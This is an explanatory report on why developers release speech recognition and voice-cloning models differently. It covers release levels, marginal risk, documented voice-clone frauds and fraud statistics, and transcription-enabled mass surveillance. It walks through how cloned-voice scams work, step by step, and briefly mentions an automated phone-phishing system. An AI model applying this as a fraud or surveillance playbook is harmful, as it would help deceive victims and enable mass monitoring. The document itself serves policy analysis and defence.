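# Should AI release decisions differ by modality? Speech recognition, voice synthesis and how to separate safe from hazardous capabilities

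## What is being released, and why recognition and synthesis are treated differently

An AI developer that has trained a model must decide how much access to give others. It can keep the model for its own staff, run it as a service on its own computers, or publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Developers decide this differently for different modalities, the kinds of data a model takes in or puts out, such as text, speech, images or biological sequences. The difference is clearest in speech, where one company published the weights of one model and withheld those of another.

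In September 2022 OpenAI published the weights and code for Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text. Eighteen months later it described Voice Engine, which can read any text aloud in a particular person's voice, using a 15-second recording of that person. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced that the company would "preview but not widely release" the technology because speech that resembles real people's voices carries serious risks, especially in an election year.

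Speech recognition and voice synthesis each cover two different functions, and the hazards do not divide along the line between recognition and synthesis. The two decisions suggest a rule of releasing recognition models and withholding synthesis models, which would be easy to apply but would not match where the hazards are.

### Four functions, not two

Speech recognition, or transcription, turns recorded speech into text, as when a phone types out a dictated message. Whisper cuts audio into 30-second pieces, converts each piece into a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each frequency is over time), and predicts the matching text. OpenAI trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, about a third of it in languages other than English. The model can also translate speech into English, and in both cases it outputs only text.

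Speaker recognition identifies whose voice is in a recording, regardless of what is said. A bank, for example, uses it to check a caller's voice before discussing an account. The US standards agency NIST, which has run public tests of the technology since the 1990s, defines the task as deciding whether a specified person is speaking in a given segment of speech.

Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, produces speech from text, as when a website reads an article aloud. In most such services, users choose from a fixed set of preset voices supplied by the developer and cannot substitute someone else's voice.

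Voice cloning is speech synthesis that imitates a particular person from a sample of that person's voice. It has ordinary uses, such as dubbing a video into another language in the presenter's own voice. Doctors testing Voice Engine also restored the voice of a young patient who had lost it to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video made for a school project.

Sorting by modality pairs transcription with speaker recognition, since both take audio in, and preset synthesis with cloning, since both put audio out. Sorting by the effect on a person instead pairs speaker recognition, which identifies an individual, with cloning, which makes an individual seem to say things they didn't say. Transcription and preset synthesis then go together because they handle words and don't need any particular person's identity. Transcription is still hazardous in another way, because it can make large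 amounts of private talk searchable.

Voice synthesis and speaker recognition also affect each other. Speaker recognition is a hazard when banks use it to control access to accounts, since a good enough voice clone defeats it, and OpenAI has urged them to stop. But OpenAI uses speaker recognition as a safeguard in its own synthesis service. Customers who want a custom voice from a recording must also upload the speaker's spoken consent, and according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the service rejects the request if the two voices do not match.

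A single model can also serve more than one of these functions. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and the six preset voices in a public text-to-speech service since that November. Each preset voice was technically a clone, made from a 15-second sample recorded by a professional actor who had taken part knowingly. The public had been hearing the model for months before OpenAI declined to release it widely. The company withheld the feature that would let users supply a recording of somebody else.

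The same blurring occurs in speech recognition. The *whisper-large-v3* model card (a document describing a model and its limits) on Hugging Face, a site for downloading models, repeats OpenAI's caution that Whisper may be able to recognise specific individuals without any modification. It may do more after fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift in the same direction. Early voice assistants transcribed a request and passed only the text to the language model. Newer systems feed the sound straight in, so the language model can also detect who is speaking and in what mood. A product can gain speaker recognition this way without anyone intending to add it.

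### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, instead of the usual two of open and closed, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. The table shows what the developer still controls at each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Everything | Google's image generator Imagen |
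| Gradual or staged | A smaller version, or access for a smaller circle, before the rest | Look for misuse between stages and delay the next one | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
| Hosted | A website or app | Filter requests, watch use, shut out a user | The image generator Midjourney |
| API (a connection for other people's software) | Answers to requests sent by a program | Log activity, cap its volume, revoke access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
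| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Offer fixes and threaten legal action over the licence | Whisper |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Much the same as for a downloadable model | The language model BLOOM |

Gradual release is a timetable that can end at any of the other levels. It can also end early, as it did when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began offering it as a hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, leaves gradual release out of its own list of levels and adds one that has since become common, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers.

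The important distinction is between models offered through an API and models that can be downloaded. For the API and the options above it in the table, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see a request and refuse it. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden, which run during live voice sessions and can halt a conversation. The same announcement includes a transcription model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which OpenAI sells by the minute, so even the company that published Whisper does not release all its recognition models as open weights. A hosted model is not necessarily dangerous, since Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property as well as misuse among the reasons developers withhold components.

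Developers lose control of a model once its weights can be downloaded, because anyone who has the file can copy it, share it, and run it on a machine the developer knows nothing about. Hosting sites can take down the page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but copies already downloaded remain. The owner of a hosted model can also correct a flaw for everyone at once, while the publisher of a downloadable one can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain, though people who could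 have used the model go without its benefits in the meantime.

Developers lose different kinds of control when they release the weights of a synthesiser and a recogniser. A hosted synthesiser can add a watermark, an inaudible pattern that marks the sound as artificial, to everything it produces. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave the watermark out or remove it. A transcript needs no such mark, but the developer of a published recogniser no longer knows who is transcribing whom.

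Publishing a model does not mean that everyone can run it, either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning who has the money, equipment and skill to use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose weights Meta published. Running it takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 in all. Tse and colleagues find such barriers somewhat reassuring, because they mostly confine misuse of the largest open models to well-resourced groups. Speech models are small enough that release and access are nearly the same. The biggest version of Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth as many as that Llama model, and takes up roughly three gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can handle. OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model too.

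The small size helps honest users just as much. A clinic can transcribe consultations without sending patients' voices to another company, and Whisper's model card points to a method for improving the model in a particular language with as little as five hours of labelled recordings. A hosted service could let users improve its model in this way, but the clinic would still have to send it patients' voices.

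### Dual use and marginal risk

Research or technology is dual use if it serves legitimate purposes but can also be used to cause serious harm. Whisper's model card says transcription could improve tools for people with disabilities, but could also make it cheaper to surveil large volumes of recorded conversation. Voice cloning can restore a patient's voice or help an impostor deceive someone over the telephone. All four speech functions are dual use, so a developer cannot decide which to release on that basis alone.

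Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, explains more of the difference in how recognition and synthesis are treated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its present form and counts Whisper among the open models it discusses. The paper reviews seven kinds of deliberate misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and finds that in most cases past studies had not clearly shown how much open models add to the risk beyond closed models and older technology such as web search.

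OpenAI's case for releasing Whisper was partly an argument of this type. In the model card, it wrote that it did not expect the cost of transcription to be the limit on surveillance projects, so a free transcriber would add little. The card offers no measurement to support this prediction. The same reasoning can count against withholding Voice Engine. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), an Associated Press report, noted that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of it to the general public. If a swindler could already buy a cloned voice elsewhere, withholding Voice Engine protected people less than it seemed to. But a paid service that keeps records and can close accounts is not a real substitute for a free copy on the swindler's own computer.

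The measure can also miss risk that builds up across releases by many developers. Each developer can correctly find that its model adds only a little risk to what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small increases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even when each release looked acceptable.

### Three possible rules

Developers could apply the same tests and limits to every model, whether it writes, transcribes or speaks. This would fit the direction of the technology, since a single model now often handles text, sound and images, and there may soon be few speech-only models for a separate rule to cover. But a common test still has to look for particular harms, and one designed for cyberattacks and biological weapons could miss the harms of voice cloning.

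Rules could instead differ by modality, which is roughly how the contrast between Whisper and Voice Engine looks from outside. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that threat modelling would necessarily differ by modality, and a transcript alone is not enough to commit telephone fraud. A regulator can also easily tell whether a model outputs sound. But such a rule would treat a preset voice reading the news the same as a clone of somebody's daughter's voice, and it would allow speaker recognition along with dictation.

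Rules could instead depend on what a function can do to a person, whatever its modality. He and colleagues argue for something close to this, borrowing the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which each part of a system gets only the information its task requires. A customer-service program that needs the caller's words would get the words but not the voice. OpenAI's hosted products have moved in the same direction by treating two kinds of speech synthesis differently. As of October 2026, any API customer can create a new voice from a written description, but creating one from a recording, which is meant to copy a real person's voice, is still limited to eligible customers who supply the speaker's consent.

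Judging a model by its function takes more work, because someone has to establish what the model can do, including things its makers never intended. On a hosted service, the developer can enforce the distinction with controls outside the model, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-4o, which produces sound directly, to a few preset voices. With open weights, the user decides whether to keep those controls, so the judgement has to cover everything the model could do after modification. According to Whisper's model card, nobody had robustly evaluated how well the model could tell speakers apart after fine-tuning.

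## How cloned voices are used in fraud and impersonation

Most frauds that use a cloned voice are older frauds with the voice added. In the "grandchild trick", which Switzerland's national cyber security centre (NCSC) calls a classic of telephone fraud, a caller pretends to be an elderly person's grandchild in need of money. Without a clone, the caller has to hope that the victim is too alarmed to notice the wrong voice, or hears the grandchild too rarely to know it. A clone removes that weakness, but the fraudster must still get a recording, choose a victim, produce the speech, place the call and collect the money, and cloning helps with only some of these steps.

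### Where cloning helps and where it makes no difference

Someone who wants to clone a voice must first get a recording of it, a small extra step that an ordinary impostor can skip. A few seconds of speech are enough, according to the Acoustical Society of America (2026). Politicians, company directors and anyone who posts videos of themselves talking have already made that much public.

Voice cloning does little to help fraudsters choose victims, and it limits whom they can target. Someone posing as a tax officer can call anyone, but someone imitating a particular daughter has to find her mother, and someone imitating a company director has to find an employee who can make payments. Social media probably helps more with this than voice models do, since people show their relatives and colleagues on it. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times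 higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020 and describes social media as a favourite of scammers.

Cloning changes the step in which the fraudster produces the speech. Without a clone, a fraudster needs a gifted mimic or a victim who won't listen closely. Cloning a voice costs very little. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) lists the price of one instant cloning service as $5 a month. Producing the speech is also the only step at which the company behind the voice model can intervene, for instance by checking that the speaker has consented.

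Fraudsters depend on the telephone network to place their calls. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call Sharon Brightwell received in July 2025 that displayed her daughter's number and used a voice that sounded like her daughter's. Because Brightwell saw the number first, she believed her daughter was calling before she heard the voice. Results from Switzerland show how much the number matters. Phone companies there had to start identifying calls from abroad that falsely displayed Swiss numbers. According to Swissinfo's *Fake authority scams fall 75% in Switzerland*, reports of calls from fake police and other officials dropped from more than 400 a month to fewer than 100 in the first month. This is only one month of data, and fraudsters may find another route. But the measure did not address voices, and few people would recognize their local police officer's voice anyway.

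Voice cloning does not help fraudsters collect the money. They still need bank accounts that nobody can trace to them, or people willing to carry cash. Fake-police schemes in French-speaking Switzerland took nearly 10 million francs from 2023 onwards, and Swissinfo describes how "mules" recruited through social media moved the money. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that US victims lost the most through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Banks can delay or question these payments whether the voice on the phone was real, cloned or imitated.

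### Calls to families

In a typical scam call to a family, the caller reports an emergency that only a quick payment can fix. In Martinez, California, callers imitated the voice of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter and said they had kidnapped her. Del Mastro wired them thousands of dollars, according to OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), a May entry in a public register of AI incidents.

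In January 2026, a 43-year-old teacher in Indore, India, lost 97,500 rupees (a little over $1,000) to a caller who sounded like a male relative and asked for money for a friend's heart surgery. She made four transfers, and the fraudsters also sent her a fake text message announcing a payment into her account, according to Free Press Journal's *Indore Cyber Crime* (2026). NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice, Dupe Indore Teacher* identifies the relative as a cousin she had last spoken to almost two years earlier, so the clone had to match a fairly old memory of his voice. Police told NDTV that this could be the first confirmed case of its kind in the state of Madhya Pradesh.

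Charles Lafkoff, a 71-year-old in Houston, lost $15,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his son. The caller was upset and said he had hit a pregnant woman while driving drunk. A different man then made a second call, according to FOX 26 Houston's *71-year-old Houstonian loses $15K to AI voice cloning scam*. When a different person makes the second call, the imitation has to be convincing only in the first, which can plausibly be short because the son is upset.

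Lafkoff thinks the voice was a clone because "it sounded exactly like my son", but that is weaker evidence than it seems. The grandchild trick worked for years on people who were sure they recognised a stranger's voice, because a frightened listener fills in what the caller leaves out. Some reported clones are probably human actors. The opposite error, failing to report a real clone, is just as likely, because a victim who believes the voice to the end, or never discusses the call with the relative, has no reason to mention AI.

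### Calls to companies

Company frauds are rarer but much larger. In January 2026 a businessman in the Swiss canton of Schwyz transferred several million francs to a bank account in Asia because a trusted business partner seemed to ask for it. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* says the calls continued for two weeks, and that he discovered the deception only after several transfers. The police were still investigating when the story appeared. This is the most impressive of the voice-only cases, because deceiving someone who knows the supposed caller well is far harder over two weeks of calls than in one tearful minute.

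In a 2024 fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video conference with what looked like senior colleagues. People often cite the case as the model of a voice-cloning attack, but the faces helped persuade the employee, so it doesn't show how well a cloned voice works alone.

CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026) reports a case involving an even larger sum, in which three men face charges over $129 million they allegedly took by sounding like real executives. The source is a blog post from a company that sells face-recognition software, which is weak evidence for a figure that size.

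A cloned voice is usually one part of a larger fraud. The NCSC describes fraudsters who copy a manager's writing style, including the usual greetings, and press employees to be discreet so that nobody follows the normal payment procedure. A company that requires a second signature for large transfers blocks the fraud even if the clone is perfect.

### Impersonating public figures

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got an automated call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. Barrington and colleagues report that he paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to make the audio, which Carpenter did with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, $1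 million. Prosecutors charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Unlike a scammer who imitates a relative, Kramer did not need to research his victims or collect money from them. Everybody knows the president's voice, so he could use one 40-second recording for all of them. Cloning doesn't help a fraudster with research or collection, so political impersonation may benefit from the technology more than theft does. Kramer's operation also left a trail through the cloning service and the phone company that led to named people.

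In 2025, impersonators of senior US officials sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to other officials and their contacts, to win their trust and then get into their accounts. The FBI issued a public warning on 15 May and another on 19 December, when the messages were still going out. Cloned voices work well in recorded messages because the listener cannot interrupt with a question. The impersonators stole information and further contacts, so there is no total financial loss to report.

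Scammers also impersonate local officials. In October 2026, police said scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice to pose as him (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*). A sheriff's voice is a middle case between a daughter's and a president's, since local people may have heard it on the news, and those who haven't will respond to his title.

### What the official figures count

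There is no official count of frauds committed with cloned voices. The closest figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of those complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million.

The label applies to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. It would cover a love letter written by a chatbot or a bogus fund that promised profits from AI trading. Investment fraud makes up most of the total.

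| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to companies) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
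| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's closest figure for the family calls is just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, in which the caller mimics a loved one in trouble. The FBI does not make clear whether every call involved a cloned voice. Cloned voices also appear in other categories of fraud, for instance in investment advertisements that copy a celebrity's face and voice, but the FBI does not count those cases separately.

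The rows are also incomplete. The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type adds up to about 13,500, which leaves nearly 9,000 that appear only in the total. The bureau thinks the AI figures for investment scams are too low, because many victims don't realise that AI played a part. There is no trend to examine either, because the FBI's comparison tables for older victims mark the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024.

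The Federal Trade Commission's figures are broader and even less informative about voices. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and almost one fraud report in three was about an impostor. The agency sorts these reports by who the scammer pretended to be, such as a bank or a government office. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert that leads the victim to move money to "protect" it. The FTC (2026) attributes a 40% rise in reports of government impostors partly to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice.

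Adding the two agencies' totals together could count the same loss twice, because the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. Both totals also exclude unreported losses.

Swiss figures have the same limitation. NCSC's *Week 52* reports 970 cases in 2025 of "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as a company's boss, up more than a third from 719 the year before. Cloned voices should be most useful in this category, but most of its methods, chiefly email, are older than cloning, and the reports are not broken down by method.

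### Whether listeners can tell

Experiments provide firmer evidence than the crime figures, but on the narrower question of whether listeners can tell a clone from the real speaker. Barrington and colleagues used the ElevenLabs service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether both were of the same person. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They were good at telling real voices apart, and the typical listener made the same mistake in only 11% of cases when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

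Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so a victim who keeps the caller talking may do a little better than these listeners. Barrington and colleagues also list earlier studies in which listeners scored between 70% and 80%, mostly on clones made with less advanced tools.

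Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found less evidence that listeners can tell cloned voices from real ones. In October 2024 they ran three experiments, each with 50 listeners in Britain, comparing 40 real voices with two kinds of synthetic voice. One kind was a clone of each real speaker, made from about four minutes of recordings. The other had no human original and was generated from a description of age, sex and accent.

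Listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time. In a later experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Invented voices, which don't copy a real person, did much worse, at 41% and 39%. At that date, cloning a real person's voice therefore made the speech sound more human, as well as imitating a particular person. Listeners also rated the clones as slightly more dominant than the real speakers, which might help a fraudster who is giving orders to an accounts department.

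Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all their clips, real and synthetic. This made the comparison fair but took away some of the cues people use to recognise a live speaker. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) instead wrote fillers such as "um" into four short scam scripts about banking, tax and prizes, and had both human speakers and stock synthetic voices read them. Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Most listeners judged three quarters of the synthetic clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be synthetic.

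The test involved only 22 people and two human speakers, so its results are weak evidence. The below-chance score suggests that the two speakers sounded artificial, as anyone may when reading a script with the "ums" written in. But none of the synthetic voices were clones, so the test still suggests that synthetic voices without a human original had become harder to spot than the ones Lavan and colleagues tested.

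None of these listeners knew the people they were hearing. This is the largest difference between the experiments and a scam call to a relative, and it could make a cloned voice either easier or harder to detect. A mother has heard her daughter speak for thousands of hours and may notice an error that a stranger would miss. But Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion and who holds that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. The experiments also asked people to judge voices, which parents don't do when they hear their child screaming on the phone.

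### How far automatic detectors help

Software can look for traces of synthesis that listeners miss, but most of it examines finished recordings, and a victim needs the answer during the call. Barrington and colleagues write that live detection remains a significant technical challenge and that monitoring every phone and video call would create privacy problems. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier work by Müller and others that found similar weaknesses in people and automatic detectors, so a detector may fail on the same clips that fool the listener.

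Because cloned-voice calls are rare, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both real and cloned voices. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for every clone it caught, and users would soon learn to ignore it. If a bank checked only calls requesting large transfers, a smaller share of the alarms would be false, because fraud is more common among those calls.

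A high score on laboratory recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector works on phone calls, where compression and background noise also interfere. Nobody should rely on a detector to decide whether to send money. A more robust check, which CaraComp and others recommend, is to hang up and ring the person back on a number already saved. This works against a clone, a human mimic or a forged caller number.

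### Has cloning changed the scale of fraud?

Šlerka thinks voice cloning has increased fraud, and describes AI voice fraud as a billion-dollar industry. The case for this view rests on cost. Carpenter's convincing imitation of a president's voice cost $150, and a scammer can now impersonate a relative on the phone using a short recording, which once took a skilled actor. Losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020, while cloning went from a specialist's tool to a cheap subscription. The official counts are also bound to be too low, because many victims don't report the fraud or don't know the voice was cloned.

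The opposing view is that most fraud doesn't require imitating a particular person's voice. FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, describes a $27 million scheme against about 2,000 elderly Americans. The scheme used pop-up advertisements, call centres in India and patient persuasion by people who claimed to be from technical support, a bank or the government. Victims don't know what a bank's support staff should sound like, so a cloned voice would have added nothing. The same applies to impersonation of officials, which accounted for 26% of all reports to the NCSC in 2025.

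The second view fits the evidence better, at least for money lost so far. Distress scams and AI-related payment frauds against companies account for about $35 million, under 0.2% of all losses reported to the FBI. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be under 2%. The investment row could include more losses involving cloned voices, but those schemes rely on fake platforms and long online conversations, and a celebrity's voice in an advertisement only attracts the victims. The rise in imposter losses since 2020 has too many other possible causes, such as toll messages and social media, to count as evidence about cloning.

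Voice cloning seems to have made a few kinds of fraud much more convincing, namely those in which the victim knows the person being imitated, and a single case can cost a company millions. If the $129 million allegation proves true, that scheme alone took more than four times what the FBI recorded for all AI-related payment fraud against companies in 2025, and a handful of similar cases would greatly increase total losses.

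Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that connected a language model to a speech synthesiser and a telephone line. It got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates without a human caller. Such a system can use any believable voice. If fraudsters replace call centres with automated calls, fraud could grow a great deal through ordinary speech synthesis, and restrictions on cloning would not prevent it.

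Better records would largely settle how often fraudsters use cloned voices and whether the clones help them. Police and banks could ask every victim of an impostor whether the caller claimed to be someone they knew, whether they recognised the voice, and whether a recording exists. Voicemails are the best place to start because an examiner can test them afterwards. Equipment seized from fraud groups and the account records of cloning services would show how often the groups pay for clones and whether they keep paying. Continued payment would be a fair sign that clones are worth the money. The most direct test would compare how often the same kind of fake emergency call succeeds with and without a clone. Researchers could not ethically run that experiment on parents, but case files from a single fraud group that switched methods would provide a close substitute.

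## How recognition is used for surveillance and identification

The people most at risk from transcription are usually those in the recordings, who may not know that anyone recorded them. A model that only outputs text can seem harmless because it doesn't deceive listeners the way a voice clone does, and because most people know transcription as dictation or subtitles.

### Searching calls that nobody had time to hear

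An agency that intercepts phone calls can easily collect more audio than its staff can listen to. An hour of conversation takes about an hour to hear, and the listener has to know the language. Agencies therefore had to choose their targets before listening. Everyone else had some protection, even on a tapped line, because nobody had time to listen to their calls.

With automatic transcription, an agency no longer has to choose which calls to listen to before it can search them. Software turns each call into text, translates it if necessary, and adds it to an index of which words occur in which calls. An analyst can then search every call at once for a name, a street or a phrase, and can look up what somebody said weeks before anyone suspected them. Text takes up far less space than sound, so an agency could delete the recordings and keep the transcripts for years.

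The transcripts don't have to be very good. A search for "rifle" finds the call if the software got that one word right, even if it garbled the rest.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

The best-documented recent case of mass storage of phone calls involves Unit 8200, an Israeli military agency comparable to the US National Security Agency. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* (August 2025) reports that in 2022 the unit began storing recordings of millions of mobile calls made by Palestinians each day on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The newspaper worked with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

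Israel had long been able to intercept these calls, since it controls much of the Palestinian phone network, but storage limited how many it could keep. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it store the calls of millions. By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. The unit usually kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to.

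Unit 8200 sources told The Guardian that officers planning an airstrike in a crowded area would examine the calls of people near the target. Some said the unit's material had been used in the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killing them afterwards. One source said that when officers wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, they looked in the archive for an excuse. Several sources also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, but it did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

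Microsoft first said that it had no information about what the unit stored and that their work together concerned cybersecurity. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its terms of service prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Six weeks later, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The Israeli military had earlier said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which seems to conflict with what Microsoft found.

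By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprinted Guardian report, says the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and appears to have left the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper.

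Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the company promised to vet national-security contracts more strictly and to review how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the September findings unchanged and confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with AI services, including translation.

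Because the service ran on its own computers, Microsoft could cut the unit off, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do. But Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists. It had promised customers not to look at their content, so during the review it examined only its own business records. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which relied partly on sources with information Microsoft could not get itself.

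### How much of this involved transcription?

The Guardian's investigation is about storing calls and playing them back. It does not mention transcription, so on its own it is not evidence that speech recognition made the surveillance possible. The closest it comes to speech recognition is "noisy message", a system that rates Palestinians' text messages by whether they contain suspicious words, which requires no transcription.

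*Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems. He said the military uses Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. He searches the text for terms and patterns, such as two people giving each other directions, and the military can compare what he finds with its own targeting systems to work out a location. This account comes from one anonymous officer, but it fits company data the reporters reviewed, which show that the military used transcription and translation tools heavily after October 2023.

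Leaked purchase records provide similar evidence. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that translation made up about half of the AI services the defence ministry bought from Microsoft in an average month of the war's first year. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 made up about a quarter, and the ministry also bought a speech-to-text tool. The records don't show what each unit did with these services. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work, though some of the services may have been used for routine tasks such as transcribing meetings.

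The unit also has its own speech recognition. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, it uses small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. West Bank commanders who don't know Arabic can now read intercepted conversations and choose people to arrest, without requesting the conversations from the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources said the models, together with large-scale surveillance, had made arrests much more frequent. Goodfriend's *Militarised AI* describes soldiers building speech-to-text software for Palestinian Arabic and tagging phrases for keyword searches.

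Together, these reports make it very likely that Israeli intelligence turns intercepted Palestinian calls into searchable text. They don't establish how much of the archive on Azure it transcribed, or whether it used Microsoft's tool or its own. There is also no evidence that it used Whisper. Mednick and colleagues discuss Whisper's errors, but the data they reviewed did not identify which OpenAI models the military used.

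### OpenAI's argument that cost is not the limit

OpenAI anticipated this kind of use in Whisper's model card and answered the concern in one sentence, which predicted that the cost of transcription would not be what limits surveillance projects. According to a summary of the card on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation, OpenAI also expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

Microsoft offers Whisper in its Azure model catalogue with a description written by ChatGPT. The description says that the cost of transcription "may limit the expansion of surveillance projects", which is the opposite of OpenAI's view.

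Prices give a rough test of who is right. OpenAI's *Whisper* page for developers lists the hosted version at $0.006 a minute, or 36 cents an hour. At the Guardian's conversion rate, an archive of 8,000 terabytes holds about 140 million hours of audio, which would cost about $50 million to transcribe. Listening to it all once would take 70,000 people a year of full-time work. The Israeli defence ministry had a three-year contract with Microsoft worth $133 million, according to the Associated Press, so it could have afforded the transcription.

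That seems to support OpenAI, but the comparison with human listeners counts against it. Transcription is affordable on this scale because software does it, and good free software makes it cheaper still. An agency that replaces its stored calls every month would have to pay to transcribe each new batch, and at OpenAI's prices the total could become large even for a state. With Whisper's weights, it would pay only for processors and electricity. Cheap transcription also affects whether storage is worth paying for, since there is little reason to store a whole population's calls if nobody can find anything in them.

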